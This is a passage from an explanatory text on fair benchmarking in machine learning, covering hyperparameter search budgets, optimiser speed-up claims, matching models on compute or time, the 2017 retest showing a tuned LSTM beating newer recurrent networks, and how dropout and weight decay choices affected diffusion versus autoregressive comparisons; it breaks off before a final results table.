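Giving each model the same number of trials also only roughly equalises tuning effort. Twenty-five trials are enough to test every combination of five values for two hyperparameters, but testing just two values for each of five hyperparameters takes 32. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) gave AdamW and Muon 23 candidate settings each on every task, and they note that equal counts don't guarantee equal coverage of the possible settings. They also calculated how a smaller search would affect the loss averaged over training. With one candidate chosen at random, it was 7.5 per cent above the best in the pool for AdamW and 13.7 per cent for Muon. With ten candidates, the figures were 0.1 and 0.7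 per cent. A very small search would therefore have favoured AdamW.

Tuning effort includes informal tuning. Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research*, recommend identical tuning budgets and say a baseline should ideally get the same attention as the new method, whether the tuning is manual or automated. This is hard with a new architecture, because its inventors have usually trained many versions before the formal search begins.

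### How the search range can decide the winner

Two searches can give both networks equal tuning effort and still pick different winners. Suppose researchers train A and B from the earlier example once at each of two learning rates. If the rates are 0.0001 and 0.0003, B wins by 2.98 to 3.02. If they are 0.0003 and 0.001, A wins by 3.02 to 3.06.

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, demonstrated the problem with VGG16, a convolutional network, on a set of small photographs. They first repeated an earlier comparison that had tuned only the learning rate and left Adam's other hyperparameters at their defaults. Stochastic gradient descent reached higher test accuracy than Adam. When they also tuned one of those other hyperparameters, ε, the difference essentially disappeared.

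The reason is that Adam divides each weight's step by √v + ε, where v tracks the size of the weight's past gradients. Normally ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If ε is much larger than √v, the denominator is almost the same for every weight, and Adam behaves much like gradient descent with momentum. The wider search included such settings, so Adam should not do much worse than gradient descent with momentum.

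Significance tests don't solve this problem, because they can measure how much scores vary between runs at the chosen settings, but not what a different search would have found. Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon that can run any searches it likes within a time limit and show researchers only some of the results. A conclusion is safe if the demon could not also have led the researchers to the opposite one. This standard is demanding, but it guarantees only consistency, so a conclusion can meet it and still be wrong about which method is better.

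A simpler precaution is to extend the range whenever the best value lies at its edge, as Xin did for the smallest model. In the search over 0.0003 and 0.001, both networks did best at 0.0003, the lower edge. Extending the range to 0.0001 would have revealed B's better result. But this can't help with a hyperparameter that nobody thought to vary, such as ε. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which restates the demon argument, recommends that researchers explain how they chose their search ranges, so that readers can judge whether the choice was reasonable.

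### What happened to claimed speed-ups after tuning

The best-documented case comes from language-model pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. AdamW has long been the standard optimiser for it, and researchers have proposed many replacements, typically claiming that they train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them against AdamW in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Their study changes the optimiser and keeps the network the same, but it isolates an error that also occurs in comparisons of architectures: crediting a new method with a gain that comes from a badly tuned baseline.

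Wen and colleagues tuned every optimiser separately. They started from settings similar to those its inventors had used, then tried a grid of values for one hyperparameter at a time, accepting a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change helped. For larger models they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values depended on scale, and for the largest they extrapolated the settings from smaller models. They defined a rival optimiser's speed-up over AdamW as the number of training tokens AdamW would need to reach the rival's final loss, divided by the number the rival used.

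| Optimiser | Claimed speed-up | 0.1 billion parameters | 0.3–0.5 billion | 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2× | up to 1.4× | about 1.3× | about 1.1× |
| Soap | 1.4× | up to 1.4× | about 1.3× | about 1.1× |
| Mars, Cautious | 2× | below 1.2× on average | below 1.2× on average | not tested |
| Sophia | 2× | not significant | not significant | not tested |

Weak baselines explain much of the difference. Several of the original papers used AdamW with settings from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, so a poorly chosen learning rate for the baseline could account for all of a claimed twofold speed-up. Soap's inventors had tuned AdamW separately, and their claim of 1.4× came closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

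A shared recipe would not have been fair either. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, another of the optimisers, and about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value would have handicapped at least one of them.

The decline with model size is less certain. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), Qiu, Chen and colleagues found that Muon and Soap stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tuned each optimiser on the smallest model, then used mathematical rules to adjust the learning rate and weight decay for wider networks. When they used the same settings for every size, this advantage quickly vanished as the models grew.

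Speed-ups are very sensitive to tuning because loss falls slowly with compute. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −α, a small relative change in loss corresponds to a relative change in compute 1/α times as large. Qiu and colleagues cite estimates of α as low as 0.05 for language models. At that value, a 2 per cent difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 40 per cent in compute, and the gap between a 1.1× and a 1.4× speed-up corresponds to about 1.2 per cent of the loss. Slightly worse settings for Muon at the largest size could produce that gap.

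Muon's weight decay may explain some of the difference between the two groups' results. Wen and colleagues adjusted only Muon's learning rate for model size, whereas Qiu and colleagues found that a constant weight-decay coefficient can work well for AdamW but badly for Muon. A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), again measured a gain of about 10 per cent for Muon with ordinary weight decay at 1.2 billion parameters. Fixing the overall size of each weight matrix instead raised the gain to between 20 and 30 per cent. The two groups' experiments also differed in data, batch size and training length, so weight decay may not be the whole explanation. Both groups' figures support the finding that tuning AdamW removes most of a claimed twofold speed-up.

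### Matching size, compute, data and time

Researchers also have to decide how large to make each network and how long to train it. They can match the networks on parameter count (the number of weights), training compute (the number of arithmetic operations), training tokens or wall-clock time, but each choice favours some designs.

| Matched quantity | Designs it tends to favour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
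| Parameters | Networks that reuse the same weights in several layers | Reuse adds computation but no parameters |
| Training compute | Networks that use only some of their weights for each token | Unused weights take up memory but need no arithmetic |
| Training tokens | Networks and optimisers that do more work per token | The extra work doesn't count |
| Wall-clock time | Designs that suit current hardware and have well-optimised software | Speed depends on the implementation |

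Dehghani and colleagues compared the standard Transformer with two variants. The Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer weights repeatedly, did well for its number of parameters but poorly for its compute. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts network that sends each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, did well for its compute and speed but poorly for its number of parameters. A researcher promoting either variant could make it look better than the other by choosing whether to match the models on parameters, compute or speed.

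Architectures usually cannot be matched on total parameters, training tokens and compute all at once. A Transformer's training compute is roughly 6 × active parameters × tokens, where active parameters are the weights the network uses for each token. A dense network uses all its weights for each token. A mixture-of-experts network with the same total number of parameters, but which uses only a fifth of them per token, needs about five times as many tokens to use the same compute.

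In *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, Xuyang Li and colleagues (2025) equalised total parameters, compute and the amount of distinct text by letting the mixture-of-experts network go over the same data several times, so the number of passes differed. In this comparison, mixture-of-experts networks with about 20 per cent of their parameters active beat dense ones. Li and colleagues also tuned the shape of the dense baseline, using published scaling rules, though the mixture-of-experts design had many more choices to optimise.

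Comparing optimisers over equal training time can reverse a result obtained with equal data. Akhtar and colleagues found that Muon reached a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 comparisons on equal data, but Muon processed less than half as much data per second. Over equal training time, Muon still led on images, while AdamW's loss on language, averaged over training, was 3 to 7 per cent lower. The models were small and ran Muon's reference software, and faster code could change the outcome. Wen and colleagues, who compared optimisers on equal numbers of tokens, cite earlier work in which a good implementation kept the extra time per step below 10 per cent.

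The same issue affects the recurrent network with the new way of reading its memory. Each of its training steps takes about six times as long as the plain network's, so Aquino-Michaels could train the plain network for 12,000 steps in the time the new version needed for 2,000. With a constant learning rate for both, the plain network solved the task in 14 of 16 runs and the new version in 13, so the new version's advantage disappeared on this task.

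Comparing networks at equal training time also requires matching each learning-rate schedule to that time. Suppose two networks are set to train for 100,000 steps, which takes the new one 8 hours and the baseline 10. At 8 hours, the baseline has completed only 80,000 steps and its learning rate is still too high. Networks tend to perform best only once the learning rate has fallen all the way, so the baseline should get a schedule that ends at 8 hours.

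Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, found this mistake in several papers on faster training. They retested the methods on two language models, with schedules that ended when the time budget ran out. For each model, they converted all training times to those of a fixed reference machine. One of the methods, layer stacking, starts with a shallow network and copies its layers to make a deeper one. On an instruction-following test, a model trained this way for 6 hours scored 38.9, against 34.2 for the baseline. With 24 hours of training, layer stacking again scored 38.9, and the baseline scored 39.5.

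## Why did a well-regularised LSTM beat newer recurrent networks?

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), all at DeepMind, tested whether newer language models had really overtaken the LSTM, a design from 1997. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, they retrained the LSTM and two newer networks with much better published scores, using an equal hyperparameter search for each. After tuning, the LSTM had the best score of the three on the main benchmark.

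### The three networks

All three are recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a set of numbers, the state, from each word to the next. The LSTM (long short-term memory) also has memory cells, which it updates at every step t:

cₜ = f · cₜ₋₁ + i · j

hₜ = o · tanh(cₜ)

Here c is the content of a cell, j is the new content the network could store, and h is the output, which goes to the next step and the next layer. The gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and its previous output. If a cell holds 2.0, the new content is −0.4, f = 0.9 and i = 0.5, the cell's updated content is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 1.6. When f stays close to 1, a cell can keep its content for many words.

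Zilly, Srivastava and colleagues introduced the recurrent highway network (RHN) in *Recurrent Highway Networks* (2016). It does more computation per word by passing the state through several gated layers in turn before reading the next word. The best published version has ten of these layers.

A program designed the third network. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a controller network to generate 15,000 recurrent cells. They trained each cell briefly and used its validation perplexity to steer the controller towards better designs. They then took the best cell, known as the NAS cell, and ran a grid search over its learning rate, dropout rates and other settings.

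The main benchmark was Penn Treebank, a text collection with 929,000 training words and a vocabulary of 10,000. It is so small that large networks overfit it easily. The published test perplexities were 78.4 for an LSTM, 65.4 for the RHN, 64.0 for a NAS network with 25 million parameters and 62.4 for one with 54 million.

These scores came from different training setups. The LSTM's score comes from *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals, 2014), which applied dropout to only some of the network's connections. The newer networks used a later form of dropout and shared one table of word vectors (embeddings) between input and output, which saves parameters. Zilly and colleagues used a fairer baseline, an LSTM with both features, but they copied its published perplexity of 73.2 too.

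They also reported that increasing the RHN's depth from one layer to ten cut perplexity from 90.6 to 65.4. They described a one-layer RHN as essentially a basic LSTM variant. However, they trained every depth with the same hyperparameters, then lowered the weight decay for the best ten-layer network only. A tuned one-layer LSTM later reached 59.5, so poor hyperparameters probably explain much of the one-layer RHN's high perplexity.

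### Dropout in a network with a memory

Ordinary dropout draws a new mask at every time step, which can destroy a recurrent network's memory. If each mask dropped each memory cell with probability 0.25, a stored value would have a 0.75³⁵ chance, or about 1 in 24,000, of surviving 35 steps.

Zaremba and colleagues applied dropout only to the connections into, between and out of the layers, not to those from one time step to the next. Information then passes through dropout a fixed number of times, however long it stays in memory. Without dropout, larger networks overfitted, so their best LSTM had 200 units per layer and a perplexity of 114.5. With dropout, they could use 1,500 units per layer and reach 78.4.

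This left the recurrent connections without dropout. *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed variational dropout, which draws one mask per sequence and so drops the same units at every step.

Semeniuta, Severyn and Barth (2016), in *Recurrent Dropout without Memory Loss*, instead applied dropout only to the new content:

cₜ = f · cₜ₋₁ + i · dropout(j)

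Recurrent dropout never erases what a cell already holds, so it can use a new mask at every step or one mask per sequence.

Melis and colleagues combined dropout at several positions and tuned each rate separately:

| Dropout rate | Where it applies | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Word vectors entering the network | New at every step |
| Intra-layer | Connections between stacked layers, except in the RHN | New at every step |
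| Output | Outputs used to predict the next word | New at every step |
| State | Recurrent connections from one step to the next | Same for the whole sequence |

### How the retraining worked

Each network had a budget of 10 or 24 million parameters in total. Melis and colleagues chose these budgets to match the two LSTMs in the 2014 paper, but their parameter counts for those LSTMs are too low. The larger one has about 66 million parameters, with 36 million in its two layers and 30 million in its separate input and output tables. The new LSTMs therefore had to beat it with roughly a third of its parameters or fewer.

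Google Vizier, an automatic tuner, searched for the best learning rate, weight decay, dropout rates and embedding ratio for each network. The embedding ratio controls how much of the parameter budget goes to word vectors. Vizier used the results of earlier trials to estimate how validation performance depends on these hyperparameters, then tried values likely to improve it. The optimiser and batch size were the same for all three networks.

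The search for the four-layer LSTM took about 1,500 trials. Melis and colleagues ran each search until it seemed to have converged, so the networks did not necessarily get equal numbers of trials. They estimate that a grid search with five values for each of six hyperparameters would need "nearly 8000" trials to get within 3 points of the tuner's best perplexity. That figure comes from 6⁵, but the correct number is 5⁶ = 15,625, about ten times as many trials as the tuner needed.

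### The retrained scores

The table gives test perplexities on Penn Treebank. For the LSTM, it shows the depth with the best validation score at each size.

| Network | Earlier published score | Retrained, 10 million parameters | Retrained, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 | 59.6 | 58.3 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 | 62.7 | 59.7 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 63.5 | 62.2 |

At the larger size, the LSTM improved on its earlier perplexity by 20.1 points, the NAS cell by 4.3 and the RHN by 3.2. The shared word table accounts for some of the LSTM's improvement, since the LSTM's perplexity was 63.2 without the table. The NAS cell had less to gain because Zoph and Le had already tuned it with similar regularisation.

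The LSTM's 1.4-point lead over the NAS cell at 24 million parameters may partly reflect a broader search. Melis and colleagues tried LSTMs with one, two and four layers, but only a one-layer NAS network. The one-layer LSTM scored 59.5, almost the same as the NAS cell's 59.7. However, at 10 million parameters, where both had one layer, the LSTM led by 3.1 points.

The LSTM also differed slightly from the standard design, in that its input gate i could not exceed 1 − f, which keeps the memory cells between −1 and 1. The standard design could also win, though not at every depth. Without the cap, the four-layer LSTM scored 61.3, behind the NAS cell and only 0.9 points ahead of the RHN, but a one-layer LSTM with 10 million parameters scored 58.9, better than either rival at either size.

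### How the choice of dropout changed the ranking

Melis and colleagues then varied the dropout on the recurrent connections of the larger LSTM and RHN:

| Dropout on recurrent connections | LSTM | RHN | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational | 58.3 | 62.2 | LSTM by 3.9 |
| Recurrent | 62.9 | 61.0 | RHN by 1.9 |
| None | 64.5 | 71.7 | LSTM by 7.2 |

Removing variational dropout hurt the RHN more than the four-layer LSTM. Only the recurrent state passes between the RHN's layers, so the removal left no dropout between them, whereas the LSTM still had intra-layer dropout.

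With recurrent dropout, the RHN beat the LSTM. A study that compared only these two networks, both with recurrent dropout, could have reported that the newer architecture was better. With the better method for each network, the LSTM leads by 2.7 points. At 10 million parameters, the LSTM won with either method.

Careful tuning also reduced the apparent benefit of variational dropout. In Gal and Ghahramani's experiments, using the same mask at every step had improved perplexity by about 15 points. Melis, Blundell and colleagues (2018), in *Pushing the bounds of dropout*, tuned an LSTM for each kind of mask and found perplexities of 56.0 with the same mask and 56.9 with a new mask at each step.

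### Settings from a similar dataset

WikiText-2 is a collection of Wikipedia text about twice the size of Penn Treebank, with a vocabulary of over 30,000 words. Researchers had often reused Penn Treebank settings on it. When Melis and colleagues did so with a 10-million-parameter LSTM, its perplexity was 83.2. Tuning the settings on WikiText-2 itself reduced this to 69.1.

The 14.1-point difference is larger than the gaps between the architectures. At the same size, the tuned NAS cell scored 75.9 and the tuned RHN 79.5, so switching from borrowed settings to its own moved the LSTM from last place to first. With 24 million parameters, the tuned LSTM scored 65.9, the NAS cell 69.8 and the RHN 75.6.

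Melis and colleagues suggest that the NAS cell may have overfitted to Penn Treebank, the dataset used to design it, but note that they would need results for deeper NAS networks to be sure. Zoph and Le had some evidence that the cell was useful elsewhere. They put it into a translation system tuned for LSTMs and gained 0.5 BLEU without retuning the system, even though the existing tuning should have favoured the LSTM.

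### Noise and search luck

To measure how much results vary by chance, Melis and colleagues retrained their best models with different seeds. The seed and small differences in the order of arithmetic operations together caused variation equivalent to about 0.4 points of perplexity on Penn Treebank and 0.5 on WikiText-2. Repeating a run with the same seed produced almost as much variation. After allowing for the limited size of the test sets as well, they concluded that a difference of 1.0 points was statistically robust for models trained this way.

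By this standard, the LSTM's leads of 3.9 points over the RHN and 1.4 over the NAS cell on Penn Treebank are both larger than chance would explain. But the threshold doesn't cover luck in the hyperparameter search, which Melis and colleagues did not measure separately. For the four-layer LSTM, most settings near the best ones gave perplexities within 3 points of the best. A somewhat worse search could therefore have raised a network's perplexity by more than 1.4 points, so the ranking of the LSTM and the NAS cell is less certain than it looks from the threshold alone.

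### A near tie on a larger dataset

Enwik8 contains 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Models predict it one character at a time and are scored by their average loss in bits per character, where lower is better. With 27 million parameters, the LSTM and the RHN both scored 1.31 and the NAS cell scored 1.40. With 46 million, the LSTM and the RHN both scored 1.30 and the NAS cell scored 1.33.

Overfitting is less of a problem on a dataset as large as Enwik8, so regularisation matters less there. Zilly and colleagues used dropout rates of up to 0.75 for Penn Treebank but no more than 0.4 for Enwik8. The near tie between the LSTM and the recurrent highway network on Enwik8 suggests that differences in regularisation explain part of the gap on the smaller datasets.

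The Enwik8 result is weaker evidence about what the architectures can achieve with enough training. Melis and colleagues trained for only 14 passes over the data, about a tenth as long as Zilly and colleagues, whose largest RHN had reached 1.27. They also passed gradients back through only 50 characters at a time. *Mogrifier LSTM* (Melis, Kočiský and Blunsom, 2019) later described this window as too small for character models. Its Enwik8 experiments used a window of 500 characters, and an LSTM with 48 million parameters reached 1.195.

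### Did the set-up favour LSTMs?

Melis and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up may have favoured LSTMs. They think it more likely that the RHN improved less because its inventors had already tuned it extensively.

The comparison may have favoured the LSTM. It was the only network tested at several depths on Penn Treebank, while the recurrent highway network (RHN) had five layers instead of the ten in its best published version. The main results also used variational dropout, although the larger RHN did better with recurrent dropout.

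On Penn Treebank, however, the newer networks scored no worse under this set-up than in their inventors' papers. Even the 10-million-parameter RHN, at 63.5, beat the published RHN of more than twice its size. Recurrent dropout improved the RHN by 1.2 points, and a change of that size would also not remove the LSTM's lead over the RHN on WikiText-2, which was about 10 points at both model sizes.

The study therefore gives strong evidence that the published scores exaggerated the benefit of the newer designs. It gives weaker evidence that the LSTM is the best of the three, because a wider search over depth and dropout methods might have helped the other two more.

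### An independent LSTM with a similar score

Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017) reached a similar score at the same time with a different recipe. In *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, they trained AWD-LSTM, a three-layer LSTM with no changes to its gates. It scored 57.3 on Penn Treebank with 24 million parameters. A version with 33 million parameters scored 65.8 on WikiText-2.

The LSTM's main regulariser was DropConnect, which sets individual weights to zero instead of activations. Half of the recurrent weights were set to zero and stayed at zero for the whole sequence. DropConnect leaves the LSTM's own computation unchanged, so it works with fast standard software. The final model also used weights averaged over the later part of training.

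Removing DropConnect raised the Penn Treebank perplexity from 57.3 to 68.9, more than removing any other part of the recipe. Replacing the weight averaging with ordinary gradient descent raised it to 63.7, and removing weight decay raised it to 61.0.

Merity and colleagues chose their settings by trial and error and used nearly the same ones for both datasets. Their result makes it unlikely that the LSTM's low perplexity depended on Google's tuner or the capped gate. It doesn't show how good the RHN and the NAS cell are, because Merity and colleagues compared their model with copied scores for both.

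### How the baseline kept improving

Melis, Blundell and colleagues soon reduced the LSTM's perplexity from 58.3 to 55.7 without retraining it, by changing only how it made predictions at test time. They averaged the predicted probabilities over many dropout masks instead of switching dropout off, and made related adjustments. The averaging smooths the probabilities, which helps with rare words. The 2.6-point gain is larger than the LSTM's original lead over the NAS cell, so comparing the new figure with the NAS cell's old one would be unfair.

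Some later papers adopted parts of the 2017 protocol. *Rational Recurrences* (2018), on another family of recurrent networks, also compared models at 10 and 24 million parameters. Other papers still copied published scores. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) reported a new cell that beat the NAS cell by more than 6 points, using the published 62.4 as the baseline. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom had already reached 59.7 with the NAS cell and less than half as many parameters. Using their score as the baseline would reduce the lead by 2.7 points.

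A new architecture could still beat a well-tuned LSTM. In *Mogrifier LSTM*, Melis and colleagues added gates that let the current input and the previous output adjust each other before the usual LSTM update. They tuned both versions with the same method. On Penn Treebank, with 24 million parameters in each model, the new gates lowered perplexity from 54.6 to 51.0. The gain was similar on WikiText-2, though the tuner also searched over two settings specific to the new gates.

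### After the Transformer

The same paper compared its LSTM with Transformer-XL, a Transformer for long texts. The two scored almost the same on Penn Treebank, at 54.6 and 54.5. On Enwik8, a Transformer-XL with 41 million parameters scored 1.06 bits per character, well ahead of the 48-million-parameter LSTM's 1.195. Melis and colleagues copied the Transformer-XL scores and warned that a fair comparison was not possible.

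Transformers then became the dominant language models, but LSTMs remained in use for small datasets. *Low-Resource Language Modelling of South African Languages* (2021) used AWD-LSTM, starting from its published WikiText-2 settings because the datasets were similar in size. The paper then tuned the model mainly on isiZulu text, and most of the improvement came from making it larger.

Researchers have also scaled the LSTM up to much larger sizes. *xLSTM* (2024) changed the gates and the memory structure, and concluded that the design could do at least as well as Transformers in language modelling. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with Transformers in 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The xLSTM models reached a lower loss for the same training compute.

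That comparison used a shared recipe, which Beck and colleagues had adapted from an earlier xLSTM model's recipe. Several of them had also helped develop xLSTM. The recipe may therefore suit xLSTM better than the Transformer, and tuning each separately could change the size of the gap.

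## Should every model get the same dropout and weight decay?

Giving every network the same dropout rate and weight decay usually favours some of them, because strong regularisation helps a network that is overfitting and harms one that is underfitting. On Penn Treebank, changing the kind of dropout reversed the ranking of the LSTM and the recurrent highway network.

Researchers who retrain baselines can follow one of three policies:

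| Policy | What it can show | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation for any model | Which design does best without added protection against overfitting | On repeated data, it favours small networks and designs that resist overfitting by themselves |
| One fixed strength for all | Which design does best at that strength | It favours the network whose own best strength happens to be closest |
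| Strength tuned for each model | Which design does best once overfitting is under control | A narrow or unequal search can still decide the winner |

The first two policies apply one shared recipe to every network. Where overfitting matters, only the third can support a claim that one architecture is better, and only if every network gets a similar hyperparameter search.

### What the best strength depends on

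Larger networks can memorise more of their training data, so they usually need more regularisation. Komatsuzaki (2019), in *One Epoch Is All You Need*, trained Transformers of several sizes for ten passes over the same amount of text. The best dropout rate was 0 for a network with 18 million parameters and 0.1 for one with 128 million. Using either rate for both would have made one of them perform worse than it could.

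Too little regularisation can make a larger network look worse than a smaller one. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained Transformers on 200 million tokens of web text. They first used the usual weight decay of 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and number of passes over the data for each model size. The 1.4-billion-parameter model had a higher loss than the 600-million-parameter one. When they also tuned the weight decay, every increase in size lowered the loss.

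The best weight decay was 0.8 for the model with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million and 3.2 for the two larger models. At the larger models' learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 3.2 removes 0.32 per cent of each weight per step, so a weight that gets no gradient from the data halves in about 220 steps. With a weight decay of 0.1, halving would take about 6,900 steps.

The amount of data matters too. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, searched for the best weight decay at five model sizes and several amounts of unique text, meaning text counted once however often the model sees it:

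| Unique tokens | 72M parameters | 140M | 257M | 664M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 200 million | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 400 million | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Quadrupling the text cut the best weight decay to a quarter at four of the five model sizes. The rise from left to right is harder to interpret because the two smallest models also did best with higher learning rates, and AdamW multiplies the weight decay by the learning rate. But the three largest models all used a learning rate of 0.001, and among them the best weight decay still doubled in every row.

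Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, fitted a formula to searches at 110 combinations of model size, unique text and number of passes:

best weight decay ∝ N^0.40 · R^0.66 / U^0.87

Doubling the number of parameters raises the best weight decay by about 32 per cent, doubling the number of passes over the data raises it by 58 per cent, and doubling the number of unique tokens lowers it by 45 per cent, with the other two quantities held fixed in each case. Results also became more sensitive to the settings for larger models and smaller datasets, so a badly chosen shared value does the most harm there.

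A formula like this can make separate tuning practical. When Baron and colleagues refitted it using only runs that took at most a sixteenth of their target model's training compute, it predicted settings close to the best for that model. But they trained Transformers with Muon, so someone comparing other architectures or using AdamW would have to fit a new formula.

Some designs resist overfitting by themselves and need less added regularisation. One example is an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. Kim and colleagues found that ensemble members generally did best with about half the weight decay and twice as many passes over the training data as a single network. For 300-million-parameter members, choosing the settings for the ensemble rather than for a single network lowered the predicted loss of a very large ensemble from 3.34 to 3.27. Comparing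 the two at the single network's best settings would therefore underrate the ensemble.

Dropout adds a further complication, because a rate of 0.1 everywhere means something different for each architecture. Dropout acts on particular parts of a network, and a Transformer has attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others, while a standard LSTM has recurrent connections instead.

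The position of dropout matters even within one network. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. Dropout of 0.1 on the attention weights stopped the validation loss from rising but did little for benchmark accuracy. The same rate in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, clearly improved both. A rate of 0.5 in those layers was too high. A fair search therefore has to cover both the position and the rate of dropout for each network.

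### Dropout in a single pass

Large language models usually train on most of their text only once. Each batch is then new to the network, so the training loss is close to the loss on unseen text, and there is little overfitting to prevent. Dropout still adds noise, and in Komatsuzaki's single-pass experiments it only slowed training down.

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested dropout on BERT-base, which learns to fill in hidden words, and on Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which predict the next token. The study used dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Its main results compare 0 with 0.1 for BERT and 0 with 0.3 for Pythia.

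All three models had the lowest loss without dropout. Without it, the Pythia models also did better on a grammar test, and BERT was better at answering questions and slightly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Liu and colleagues also tried a rate of 0.15 on the larger Pythia model, which did less harm than 0.3. Using dropout only for the first 35 per cent of training, an idea from earlier work on underfitting, was also worse than no dropout. They did not retune the learning rate for each dropout rate, which might have narrowed the gaps.

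A leftover default can therefore handicap a baseline. Older Transformers such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used a dropout rate of 0.1, while papers on newer models such as LLaMA report none. If a researcher retrains GPT-2 for a single pass over the data with its original dropout but trains a new network without any, the new network has an advantage unrelated to its architecture. Switching dropout off for both is sensible here and requires no hyperparameter search.

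Weight decay affects how quickly the weights change relative to their size even when a network isn't overfitting, so turning it off for such a network would be a mistake. In the optimiser tests by Wen and colleagues, the best weight decay for AdamW was about 0.1.

Researchers should not switch dropout off for small datasets that a network trains on for many epochs, such as Penn Treebank or many graph benchmarks. Liu and colleagues themselves turned it on when they fine-tuned BERT on question answering, because that stage went over the data more than once.

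### Did diffusion models beat a weak baseline?

Compute for training language models is growing faster than the supply of new text, so researchers are again interested in training for many passes over the same text. In 2025, two groups reported that a different kind of language model did better than the usual kind when trained this way.

The usual kind of language model is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion language model is trained on text with a random share of its tokens hidden, and learns to predict them from the visible tokens on both sides. To generate text, it starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps. Both kinds can use the same Transformer layers, so the comparison is mainly between two training objectives, but choosing a fair weight decay is the same problem as it is for two architectures.

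In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. Every model had the same hyperparameters, including a weight decay of 0.1. On 100 million tokens, the best diffusion model reached a loss of 3.55 after 500 passes over the data, and the best autoregressive model reached 3.71 after 50. With more passes, the autoregressive models overfitted while the diffusion models kept improving. They advised anyone short of data to use diffusion models.

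*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, a diffusion model trained for 480 passes over 1 billion tokens scored 56 per cent, against 41 per cent for an autoregressive model.

Both groups thought their shared settings might favour the autoregressive models, since those settings came from work on autoregressive training. But that work had not established the right weight decay for dozens of passes over the data. Prabhudesai and colleagues took their hyperparameters from an earlier study of training on repeated text, and Xu and colleagues point out that this study had kept weight decay fixed at 0.1.

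Masking also regularised the diffusion models. A text of L tokens can be masked in 2^L ways, so a diffusion model rarely trains on exactly the same problem twice, even when the text is repeated many times, whereas an autoregressive model trains on the same predictions in every pass. With equal weight decay, the diffusion models were therefore much more heavily regularised overall.

Two experiments support this explanation. Gao and colleagues masked an autoregressive model's inputs in the diffusion style, and its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 46.8 to 48.0 per cent, almost the same as a diffusion model's 48.1. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained an autoregressive model to predict the tokens in 16 orders, and its loss came close to that of their diffusion models.

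Both groups that favoured diffusion had tried regularising the autoregressive models more strongly. Prabhudesai and colleagues dropped 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the attention weights, which did not lower the loss. Ni and colleagues dropped between 10 and 90 per cent of the neurons' outputs, which helped but did not close the gap. They concluded that the diffusion models had an advantage beyond regularisation.

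Gao and colleagues got a different answer by trying other positions and a stronger weight decay:

| Training method | Average accuracy on six benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive, weight decay 0.1 | 46.8 |
| Diffusion | 48.1 |
| Autoregressive, weight decay 0.5 | 49.95 |
| Autoregressive, dropout of 0.1 in feed-forward layers | 51.3 |

Either change was enough to put the autoregressive model ahead. Attention dropout, which Prabhudesai and colleagues had tried, was the least useful kind of dropout in these tests, which may explain why it failed. Accuracy was still improving at a weight decay of 0.5, the highest value Gao and colleagues tried, so a higher value might have done better. But Gao and colleagues report no diffusion model with these stronger settings, so their comparison is also one-sided, this time in favor of the autoregressive model.

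### The 2026 retest

In June 2026, Xu and colleagues strengthened the weight decay for both kinds of model. They trained models of three sizes on 100 million unique tokens, and reached these validation losses:

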